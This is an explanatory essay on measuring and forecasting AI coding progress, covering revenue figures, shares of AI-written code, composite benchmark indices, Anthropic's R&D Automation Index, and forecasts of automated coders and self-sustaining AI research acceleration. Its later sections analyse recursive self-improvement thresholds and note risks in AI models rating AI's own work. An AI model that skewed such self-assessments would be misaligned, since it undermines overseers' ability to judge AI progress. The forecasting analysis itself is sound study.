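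Adding up the revenue of several companies can count the same money twice. Suppose a programmer pays $100 for a coding tool, and the tool's maker pays Anthropic $60 for the underlying model. The two companies have $160 in combined revenue, but the programmer spent only $100. For a question about total spending, the sum should include only sales to final users or exclude what the companies pay one another. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude. When a model is resold, its developer may book either the full price or only what remains after the reseller's cut, depending on which company is the seller under accounting rules. Two model developers with identical sales could therefore report different revenue.

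Revenue also depends on having enough computers to serve customers. Anthropic's booked revenue rose 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and 47% between the second and third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearing saturation, but a shortage of computing power could also explain the slowdown. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing power under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. A company has little reason to pay that premium if it has capacity to spare, although Anthropic may have wanted some of the computers for training new models.

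The October figures are evidence against the saturation explanation. The run rate rose about 14% in one month, from $71 billion to $81 billion, after rising only about 9% over the previous two months, if Reuters' source was right about July. One good month isn't conclusive, since a few large bills could account for part of the rise. But the earlier slowdown was weak evidence about ability anyway, because a shortage of computers can slow a developer's revenue without changing how well its model codes.

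A single company can also grow in a flat market by taking customers from its competitors. If spending on coding tools stays at $100 billion and one company's share rises from 30% to 45%, its revenue grows by half. Large customers make these shifts bigger. Anthropic's five largest provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so its total could change noticeably if one of them switched supplier.

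### A disputed starting figure

The AI Digest survey for 2025 reduced the market-share problem by asking for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, calculated as December's revenue times twelve. It still left out competitors such as Google, and it gave forecasters a starting figure for 2024 that may have been wrong.

In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes how the 2024 baseline affected her forecast of AI revenue. The organisers put the 2024 figure at about $4.5 billion, and she predicted about $17 billion for December 2025. The question resolved at about $30.5 billion, 6.8 times the 2024 figure. This surprised her because other sources had told her that AI revenue was growing three- or fourfold a year. A friend who looked into it thought the 2024 figure should have been about $6.4 billion, which would mean revenue grew 4.8-fold.

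Cotra thinks she made her forecast by multiplying the organisers' figure by the growth she expected, which works out at a factor of about 3.8. Applying that factor to $6.4 billion instead gives about $24 billion. Actual revenue was 79% above her forecast but only 26% above $24 billion, so the low starting figure may account for more than half of her error. AI Futures Project reports that survey respondents as a group also underestimated revenue growth. The low starting figure could have misled many of them too.

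Cotra first suspected a different mistake, that she had misread the question as asking for revenue over the whole of 2025, which did turn out very close to $17 billion. That total also allows a rough check on the disputed 2024 run rate. Given a run rate of $30.5 billion in December 2025, the formula for steady growth gives 2025 revenue of $14.7 billion if the 2024 run rate was $4.5 billion, and $16.5 billion if it was $6.4 billion. The $6.4 billion figure fits better, but faster growth early in the year would also have raised the total, so the check is suggestive at most.

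Growth factors are easy to get wrong even when nobody disputes the starting figure. Cotra's median forecast for the same three companies in December 2026 is $110 billion, which she describes as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion. Questions about a dollar level avoid this problem at resolution because the answer doesn't depend on the starting figure. Questions about growth should specify the starting figure in advance.

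### How much code AI writes

Adoption figures measure how many people or companies use AI, or how much of their work it does, but not the monetary value of that use. The most quoted figures are the shares of code that AI writes at the companies that develop it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025, he gave a figure of well over 30%, but for code that involved people accepting AI suggestions. Under the second description, a change could count even if the engineer accepted one suggested line and wrote the rest.

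The unit of measurement matters as much as the wording. Suppose a team makes ten changes in a day. An AI agent writes one of them, with 910 lines, and people write the other nine, with 10 lines each. AI has written 10% of the changes and 91% of the lines.

Two of Anthropic's own figures seem hard to reconcile. According to Mint, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If both figures measured the amount of code, the 10% that Claude didn't write would be 4.5 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. It is hard to believe that engineers now write that much more by hand. More likely, either the 90% is a share of contributions and Claude's are much larger than the rest, or the remaining 10% includes code from other automatic tools. In either case, combining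 the two figures, or comparing the 90% with Google's, would be misleading.

A share also can't go above 100%, so Anthropic's figure of 90% can rise by at most 10 points. An increase to 99% would add only nine points, but it would be a large change in how people work, since they would write one contribution in a hundred instead of one in ten. The ratio of AI-written to human-written contributions would show the change better, rising from 9 to 99. Even at 100%, people might still decide what to build and check the results, and the share of code wouldn't measure how much of that work AI had taken over.

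Outsiders can count some AI-written code because Claude Code, by default, names Claude as a co-author in its commits. An outside analysis that Anthropic cited in February 2026 put Claude Code's share of public GitHub commits at 4%, double that of a month earlier. At that pace, the share would have passed 100% within five months, so the trend had to slow whatever happened to the models. Such counts miss private code, where companies do most of their work, and commits by users who have turned the label off. Daniotti and colleagues' much higher figure, 29% of new Python functions in the US, comes from a program that recognises AI-written code even when it isn't labelled.

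### Users, customers and the Census survey

In the same February announcement, Anthropic said that weekly Claude Code users had doubled since 1 January and that business subscriptions had quadrupled. Claude Code's run rate had more than doubled over the same period, so average revenue per user hadn't fallen. A count of weekly users doesn't measure how heavily people use a tool, because someone who tries it for five minutes counts as much as someone who runs agents all week.

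Much of Anthropic's growth has come from existing customers. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900%. According to The Indian Express, this means that a group of customers that spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900. Total revenue in the third quarter was 12.3 times its level a year before. If the two figures cover the same period, customers who were already paying a year earlier provide about three-quarters of current revenue, and a count of customers would have missed most of the growth.

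A count of large customers can rise because existing customers spend more, even if no new companies adopt the tool. The number of Claude customers who had spent at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months rose from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later. A company that spent $12,000 in the first year and nine times as much in the second would have joined this group without being a new customer. The count will also saturate among the largest companies. More than half of the Fortune 500 had passed the threshold by September 2026, according to Financial Express, so that share can't double.

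In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI, which provides a measure of adoption that doesn't depend on AI companies. Until late 2025, the bureau asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services. It then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the reported share rose from about 10% to about 18%. A forecast made in the summer of 2025 that the share would stay below 15% until the end of the year would have been wrong because of the new wording, even if no firm had changed its behaviour.

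Starting a new trend at the change of wording is safer than joining the two series by multiplying the older values by 1.8. Multiplying assumes that the broader question would always have given a figure 1.8 times as high, but firms may have adopted AI for emails and marketing at a different pace from AI for making their products. It is also safer to require that any forecasting question resolve on the new wording.

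The Census figure is also a weak indicator for coding. A restaurant whose owner drafts menus with a chatbot counts the same as a software company whose agents write nearly all of its code. Most firms write no software, so coding agents could improve enormously with the share barely changing.

Companies may take a long time to adopt a tool that already works, because they first need to negotiate contracts, check its security and change how their teams review code. They can also adopt a tool too early, for example because managers have set targets for AI use or fear falling behind, and the extra code may never reach a release. Anyone forecasting the automation of ordinary software work has to account for these delays and false starts. They matter less when forecasting the automation of AI research, because AI companies can use a new model in their own work before anyone else can buy it.

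## Composite indices of coding ability

A composite index combines several measures into one number by a stated rule. It is meant to reduce the effect of any one measure's faults and to remain usable when one of its parts stops being useful. The simplest kind averages benchmark scores, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis does to rank coding agents. Epoch AI instead fits a statistical scale to dozens of benchmarks, most of them not about coding. Anthropic's index splits AI research into tasks and rates how much of the work its Claude models do.

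### Averaging benchmarks

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an equal-weight average of three benchmarks. In the November 2026 edition, these consist of 132 FrontierCode tasks, 66 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, and 124 questions about how a codebase works. Each agent attempts every task three times.

The index gives each benchmark equal weight, so a task counts for more if its benchmark has fewer tasks. One Terminal-Bench task makes up 1/198 of the index, twice the share of one FrontierCode task (1/396).

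The weights can also decide which agent leads. Suppose agent A scores 40% on FrontierCode, 70% on Terminal-Bench and 50% on the questions, while agent B scores 52%, 55% and 49%. With equal weights, A leads 53.3 to 52.0. A forecaster who cares most about code that maintainers would merge might count FrontierCode double, and then B leads 52 to 50. Neither weighting is wrong, so the answer to a forecasting question about which agent ranks first can depend on the weights the publisher chose.

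The index also reflects factors other than coding ability. Some of its tasks involve finding and exploiting security holes, and AI companies often block such requests. Artificial Analysis retries a blocked attempt up to ten times and scores it zero if it is still blocked, so a company that blocks 2% of attempts can lose up to two points. A company could therefore fall in the ranking after tightening its safeguards, even if its model codes as well as before.

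### What happened when one benchmark was replaced

The first edition, in May 2026, included a selection of hard SWE-bench Pro tasks. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced them with DeepSWE, within months of CAIS adding SWE-bench Pro to its own dashboard as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

The switch to DeepSWE raised GPT-5.5 in Codex from 65 to 76 points, past Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at 73, although neither agent had improved. Each benchmark supplies a third of the index, so an 11-point rise means that GPT-5.5 scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on the tasks it replaced. Opus 4.8 had been ahead before the switch, so it must have had more than 65 points and gained less than 8.

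According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, Artificial Analysis made the same replacement in its general Intelligence Index. That single decision could have caused GPT-5.5 to rise in both rankings, but a forecaster might have taken the second rise as confirmation of the first.

By November, Artificial Analysis had published eight editions of the coding index in about seven months. It replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode in October and swapped the Terminal-Bench tasks for harder ones. It kept the questions about codebases throughout but changed their scoring four times. Anyone who predicted the year-end top score in May was predicting results on a version of the index that did not yet exist.

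### Linking one edition to the next

Statistical offices have a similar problem with price indices, because the goods people buy change. They price the old and new baskets in the same month and use each basket only to measure its own change. Suppose the old basket costs $200 in January and $210 in June, a rise of 5%. The new basket costs $250 in June and $260 in December, a rise of 4%. With January at 100, the December index is 100 × 1.05 × 1.04, or 109.2, and the $40 gap between the baskets in June does not affect it.

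An overlap can also link editions of a coding index, but multiplying works badly for scores with a maximum. Suppose the best agent in June scores 66% on the old edition and 40% on the new one, and by December the best score on the new edition is 70%. Multiplying, as a price index does, puts December's score on the old edition at 66 × 70/40, or 115.5%, which is impossible. Adding the 30-point gain gives 96%. The odds of success on the new edition rise 3.5-fold, from 0.67 to 2.33. Applying that factor to the old edition's odds of 1.94 gives 6.8, or a score of 87%. The odds method can never go above 100%, but the gap between 87% and 96% comes entirely from the choice of method.

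A basket of goods also has one price in a given month, but the link between two editions differs from agent to agent. In June, the link was 11 points for GPT-5.5 and less than 8 for Opus 4.8. A publisher should therefore run several agents on both editions and use the average link. If the links differ widely, forecasters shouldn't trust the joined series much. Linking also can't settle a ranking. GPT-5.5 was behind Opus 4.8 in one edition and ahead in the next, and both results are correct for the tasks in those editions.

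Small errors build up along the chain. Eight editions need seven links. If each link is uncertain by two points and the errors are independent, the uncertainty between the first and last editions is 2 × √7, or about 5.3 points.

Linking is much easier when only the grading changes. Artificial Analysis kept the agents' output from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and regraded it with the corrected tests of version 4.1. Each attempt can therefore have a score under both versions, so luck in a new run can't affect the comparison.

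### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, build the linking into the index itself. Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with new results added and the numbers rescaled. The method gives every model an ability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, both on the same scale, and predicts each score with a logistic curve:

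score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Each benchmark has its own slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose ability is 1 unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and one that is 4 units above should score 98%. Increasing the gap between ability and difficulty from 0 to 1 adds 23 points to the score, but increasing it from 4 to 5 adds only about 1. Chance could easily hide a one-point difference, so a nearly solved benchmark gives little information about how good the best models are.

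A harder benchmark can replace an older one on the same scale if some models have been tested on both. Suppose a model scores 88% on the old benchmark, which puts it 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty, and 12% on a new one with the same slope, which puts it 2 units below. The new benchmark is then 4 units harder. A later model that scores 73% on the new benchmark is 1 unit above its difficulty, and so 5 units above the old one's. This would be hard to tell from the later model's score on the old benchmark, which would be about 99%.

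Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark with another. They then searched by computer for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best predicted the actual scores. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so they had to choose a zero point. They used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

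The links are weakest for the newest benchmarks. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the benchmark could be slightly or vastly too hard for them. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. The method also assumes that scores can approach 100%. If faulty tasks cap scores at 84%, a better model gets the same score as a worse one when both reach the cap, and the curve shows no progress.

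### How the Epoch index has performed

METR's time horizon offers a check on the scale. Ho and colleagues fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from ability, using about 60% of the models METR had measured, then tested it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation. Their formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, while METR's estimates at the time were 5.4 minutes and 2.3 hours. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified alone were worse than guessing the average time horizon for every model.

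Progress on the index has also sped up. A straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up AI research would like the index to give early warning of the acceleration. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data. Their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But when the pace hadn't changed, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so an apparent acceleration is a reason to look for other evidence.

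The answer can also depend on which models are included. In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic that drew on scores for unreleased models. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic has made about twice as much progress per month on the index since October 2025 as it did before. He accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. Anthropic also has its own version of the index, built mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's. Anyone writing a question about "the index" therefore has to specify whose version counts and whether a model must be public.

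A model's past score can also change without a retest, because every new result changes the fit for all models and benchmarks. OpenAI's o1 had a score of 142.3 in one of Epoch AI's tables and 142.67 in a later one, a small revision compared with the 90% range of 140.9 to 143.7. Revisions can be bigger when the set of benchmarks changes. The number of benchmarks was 38 in the paper, 37 in the 2026 survey question on the index, and 41 in Epoch AI's documentation by June 2026.

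A point on the scale has no plain meaning. Epoch AI calls a score by itself "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected benchmark results. A version of GPT-5 nano scores 138.8 and solved 8% of the private FrontierMath problems, while a version of GPT-5 mini scores 142.0 and solved 19%. Someone asked to predict a score of 170 would have to work out what that implies for real tasks, with little help from existing models, which all score lower.

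### What a coding version would need

The Epoch index measures general ability. Only a handful of the paper's 38 benchmarks are mainly about writing software, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and GSO-Bench, which tests how well models can make programs faster. The rest cover subjects such as mathematics, common sense and recognising places in photographs. The index could rise because models got better at mathematics, even if their coding ability stayed the same.

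On SWE-bench Verified, the fitted curve predicts too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code than Google does. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is general ability, and the second, which he calls "Claudiness", is a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models.

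Ho and colleagues say others could apply their method to a chosen set of benchmarks if enough models have been tested on more than one of them. A coding version would need benchmarks that range from easy to very hard, and testers would have to keep running some older models on new benchmarks and some newer models on old ones. Companies have little reason to do this. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and every such decision removes a possible link between older and newer models.

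Coding scores also depend heavily on the harness. If a model were tested with a good harness on one benchmark and a poor one on another, the second benchmark would look harder than it is. Using the same harness on both would avoid this. Ho and colleagues leave out results from harnesses built specially for SWE-bench, partly because few such systems have scores on other benchmarks.

The choice of benchmarks also sets the weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves is much like counting it twice. A coding index that included SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual would heavily weight one kind of task, repairing a repository until hidden tests pass. Fitting the curve to individual tasks would help, but publishers would have to release results for each task.

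### Errors that averaging can't remove

Averaging works well against errors that are unrelated. If each benchmark's error has a typical size s, and the errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation r, the error of an average of k benchmarks is

s × √(1/k + (1 − 1/k) × r)

With a typical error of 4 points, this gives:

| Benchmarks in the average | Error if unrelated | Error if correlation is 0.5 |
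|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 38 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

Adding benchmarks to a composite index always reduces its error if the benchmarks' errors are unrelated. But if those errors have a correlation of 0.5, most of the reduction comes from the first few benchmarks, and the index's error can't fall below 2.8 points no matter how many are added.

Sampling error from a limited number of tasks is mostly unrelated between benchmarks, but leaks are often correlated because many benchmarks use public projects. In Cursor's experiment, closing the leaks in SWE-bench Pro lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by about 14 points. Leaks of that size would add about 4.7 points to an equal-weight index of three benchmarks if they affected only one of them, and about 14 points if they affected all three.

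A shared grader can cause the same problem. In Artificial Analysis's current index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judges both the written criteria in FrontierCode and the answers about codebases. If it gives higher scores to some models' style of explanation, the bias affects two of the three benchmarks. A coding index gains more from a component with a different kind of grader, or from a field measure, than from another benchmark like those it already has.

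### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

An index can also be built from the parts of a job. The US government's O*NET database does this for about 1,000 occupations, and economists use it to study which work AI might affect. Its descriptions are too broad for tracking AI research. One task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which covers nearly everything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes more than 60 narrower tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they appear. Its authors rate each task on this scale:

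| Level | Part played by AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it |
| 3 | Does large parts under a person's close direction |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

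Anthropic applied the scale to its own work in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of the company's AI research and development at level 4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

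The index tracks the automation of AI research more closely than any coding benchmark does, because it covers the actual work. But it depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between close direction and supervision. If 26% of the work is at level 4 and more than 90% is at level 3 or 4, at least 64% is at level 3. A slightly more generous rater who moved a tenth of that work up a level would raise the index from 26% to about 32%. Averaging over many tasks wouldn't correct this, since the same models rate all of them.

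Counting the work above a line also makes steady change look uneven. Suppose tasks are spread along the scale in a bell curve, and the whole curve moves up at a constant speed. If the share above the line goes from 1% to 26% in six months, it will reach about 85% in the next six and then level off near 100%. A straight-line forecast would give 51%. The real spread may be quite different, but a forecaster shouldn't treat a sudden rise in the index as proof that automation is speeding up, or a later slowdown as proof that it has stalled. The average level of the work, or the share at each level, would be a better guide.

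The share of work an AI leads also depends on how the amount of work is measured. Suppose a team spends 50 hours a week on coding and 50 on planning. Claude then takes the lead in coding, and people need only 5 hours a week to supervise it. Claude leads half of the work if it is measured by the original hours, but 9% (5 of 55 hours) if it is measured by the hours people spend now. The share would be far higher if it were measured by activity, since Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August.

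Even a very high share might not mean that AI research runs at machine speed, because the remaining tasks could hold up the rest, as code review does at some software companies. Epoch AI says it would be hard to know which tasks matter most for rapid self-improvement, and that AI systems may not need some of them. For example, people write memos to tell colleagues what they have learned, but AI systems may have other ways to pass on their findings. The list of tasks would then have to change as the work did, which brings back the problem of linking editions.

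Anthropic chooses the records, the rater and the publication date, and it has an interest in the result. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the figures came out days after the company's chief executive called for a slowdown in AI development. A high number supports that call and could also impress investors. Both motives are reasons to want a second rater, though neither shows that the number is wrong.

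For its November study, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models and interviewed the company's researchers. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The faster pace fits with a growing role for Claude, but it can't confirm a 26% share of the work. Anthropic removed much of the report before publication, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

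Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly and to give outside evaluators access similar to its own staff's. Those evaluators could rate a random sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings. If they put 15% of the sample at level 4 where Claude put 26%, a forecaster would know that the choice of rater affects the figure more than several months of change does. A forecasting question about the index could then use the outside evaluators' figure.

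## What forecasters think coding progress predicts

Forecasters who agree about next year's coding scores can still disagree about what they will lead to. Epoch AI illustrates this with Eli Lifland, who at the time expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2031, and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, who thinks it is several decades away. They differ crucially in how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, people who expected machines to outdo human workers at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

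Some forecasters expect coding progress to speed up AI research, some take it as a sign of greater general ability in AI, and some expect it to change the economy. Others think it predicts little beyond performance on well-specified software tasks. A forecaster can hold more than one of these views, but each view makes a different indicator worth following.

### Faster AI research

AI research involves a lot of programming, so a system that codes well can help to build its successor. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the *AI 2027* scenario also assumes that very strong coding agents will develop into research agents that understand experiments better. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback from AI systems helping to build better ones could overcome diminishing returns, the tendency of each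 improvement to take more work than the last.

The AI Futures Project has one of the most detailed forecasts of this kind. In August 2026, it updated its predictions for the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The predictions assume that development goes as fast as technically possible.

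The project used to derive this date from METR's time horizon. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree about how much time horizon growth will speed up. The project now also uses uplift, which it gives the most weight, and the leading AI company's revenue. Its forecasters find it easier to estimate an Automated Coder's uplift than its time horizon or revenue, and they expect uplift to grow more steadily than time horizons. They concede that time horizons are easier to measure.

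A simple version of the uplift method needs three numbers: the current uplift u, the uplift U that an Automated Coder would provide, and the number of months d it takes the gain from AI to double. The gain is the uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference.

Months remaining = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the Automated Coder's uplift at 20. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The Automated Coder would then arrive in spring 2028.

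The current uplift of 2 is a compromise between very different estimates. METR's second trial implies 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026. The doubling time also draws on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain (uplift minus 1) grew from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthens this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was ahead of the company's long-term trend, and then to 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who think growth is slower.

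If staff always overstate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is still right but the starting point is too high. The table shows how many months the formula gives until an uplift of 20:

| Current uplift | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Gain doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 |

The endpoint matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32 (the median in the project's full model) adds only about 3.5 months to Kokotajlo's forecast. The method's main weakness is therefore that nobody has a good measurement of uplift today.

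The revenue method starts from a past pattern in which the leading company's revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecasters expect growth to slow and have to guess what revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck by how closely the three methods agreed, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that fit their existing views. His colleague Brendan Halstead thinks the model is overconfident and lowers its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

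The project has since updated these dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi describes an update to shorter timelines that followed METR's November study of Anthropic.

### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

AI could speed up research once without making it faster and faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power. In the version of their model that they fill in with data, this requires

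r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from 1% more research effort, e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and c is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, and c at 6.5. So e must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that level, one extra point raises research effort by 15%, which makes algorithms 15% more efficient and so adds one more point. Below it, each round adds less than the one before.

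They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff now work four times as fast, each point has made them about 9% more productive, since 1.09 raised to the 16th power is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have taken at least a ninefold increase in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold increase would give only about 4% per point.

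The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. That figure would roughly double r and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a return of 9% would be enough. Their conclusion that the loop is too weak is therefore tentative, as they acknowledge.

They also think the return per point is rising, and the AI Futures Project's simple model implies the same. ECI scores rise by about 15 points a year, so if the gain from AI doubles every 5 months, the return per point approaches 11% as uplift grows. If the gain doubles every 3.5 months, the return approaches 16%, just above the threshold. This comparison is too favorable to AI, because research also involves waiting for experiments. The AI Futures Project notes that limits on computing power make the uplift for AI research as a whole much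 lower than for coding.

Even an acceleration that passes the threshold may be brief. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step 100 times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by just under half, and further improvements to it hardly matter. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

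### Evidence from inside AI companies

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, that shortfall would correspond to a current uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6, between METR's trial results and Kokotajlo's estimate.

Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's record of its own research tasks from January to July 2026. Without human help, the company's agents completed 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and the results for July were similar to those for the whole period. Naam calculates from GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score that the model should have managed tasks of about four hours on METR's scale.

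Progress no longer looks flat in OpenAI's later data, which use a revised method and show success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling between March and October. Naam now argues that progress is much slower than forecasters predicted. He puts the task length for 80% success at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

But an 80% standard is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of requests fail because they are ambiguous or a tool breaks. An agent then has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall (0.80/0.85). If success falls with task length along METR's curve with a β of 1, those failures cut the measured 80% horizon by three quarters. Naam's figure for OpenAI includes an adjustment for such failures, and he says uncertainty about its size doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

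Requiring higher reliability changes forecasts less on METR's well-defined tasks. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the projected dates by only a few months on the recent trend, or about a year on the long-run trend. A forecaster who thinks unreliability will hold AI back by many years therefore needs evidence from messier work, such as OpenAI's and Google's records.

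METR's study of Anthropic is evidence for a stronger feedback loop. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's internal index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders will find it hard to judge between the two explanations because Anthropic cut parts of METR's report.

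For anyone who cares mainly about faster AI research, the best indicator would be how much AI speeds up that research as a whole. Surveys of programmers measure only part of this speedup, and trials such as METR's have so far mostly covered work outside AI companies.

### Greater ability in general

Coding progress may also be a sign that AI systems are improving at most things. Scores on different subjects tend to rise together, which is why a single index can summarise them. Automated research could strengthen this connection by improving the methods developers use to train models for every kind of work. The AI Futures Project expects its Automated Coder to lead eventually to an AI that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

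Cunningham and colleagues doubt that an acceleration would spread so evenly. A computer can quickly check whether a change makes training more efficient, so AI systems may become very good at finding such changes while improving slowly at work that is hard to check. In their model, this narrow ability is enough to sustain the feedback loop, even if the broader abilities that matter to the economy don't accelerate. Narrow progress could still spread, for example if the systems found a way to learn from far fewer examples.

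*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* objects that a system can't get good at solving problems without a source of those problems. For many kinds of work, the problems come from contact with the real world, which is slow and expensive. If this is right, AI systems couldn't reach general superhuman ability through research done only inside a data centre.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records (superforecasters), expects AI to complete long coding tasks many years before AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. The median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both groups think AGI is about 80%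 likely to arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Part of the 20-year gap comes from a demanding definition of AGI. A system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A single difficult occupation could delay that for years. The dates also leave out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it would move the experts' even-odds date to between 2050 and 2065.

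The panel's short-term coding forecasts quickly looked too low. Experts predicted that the best 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This is a reason to expect models to complete eight-hour tasks before 2030, but it affects the expected AGI date only as far as coding ability carries over to other occupations.

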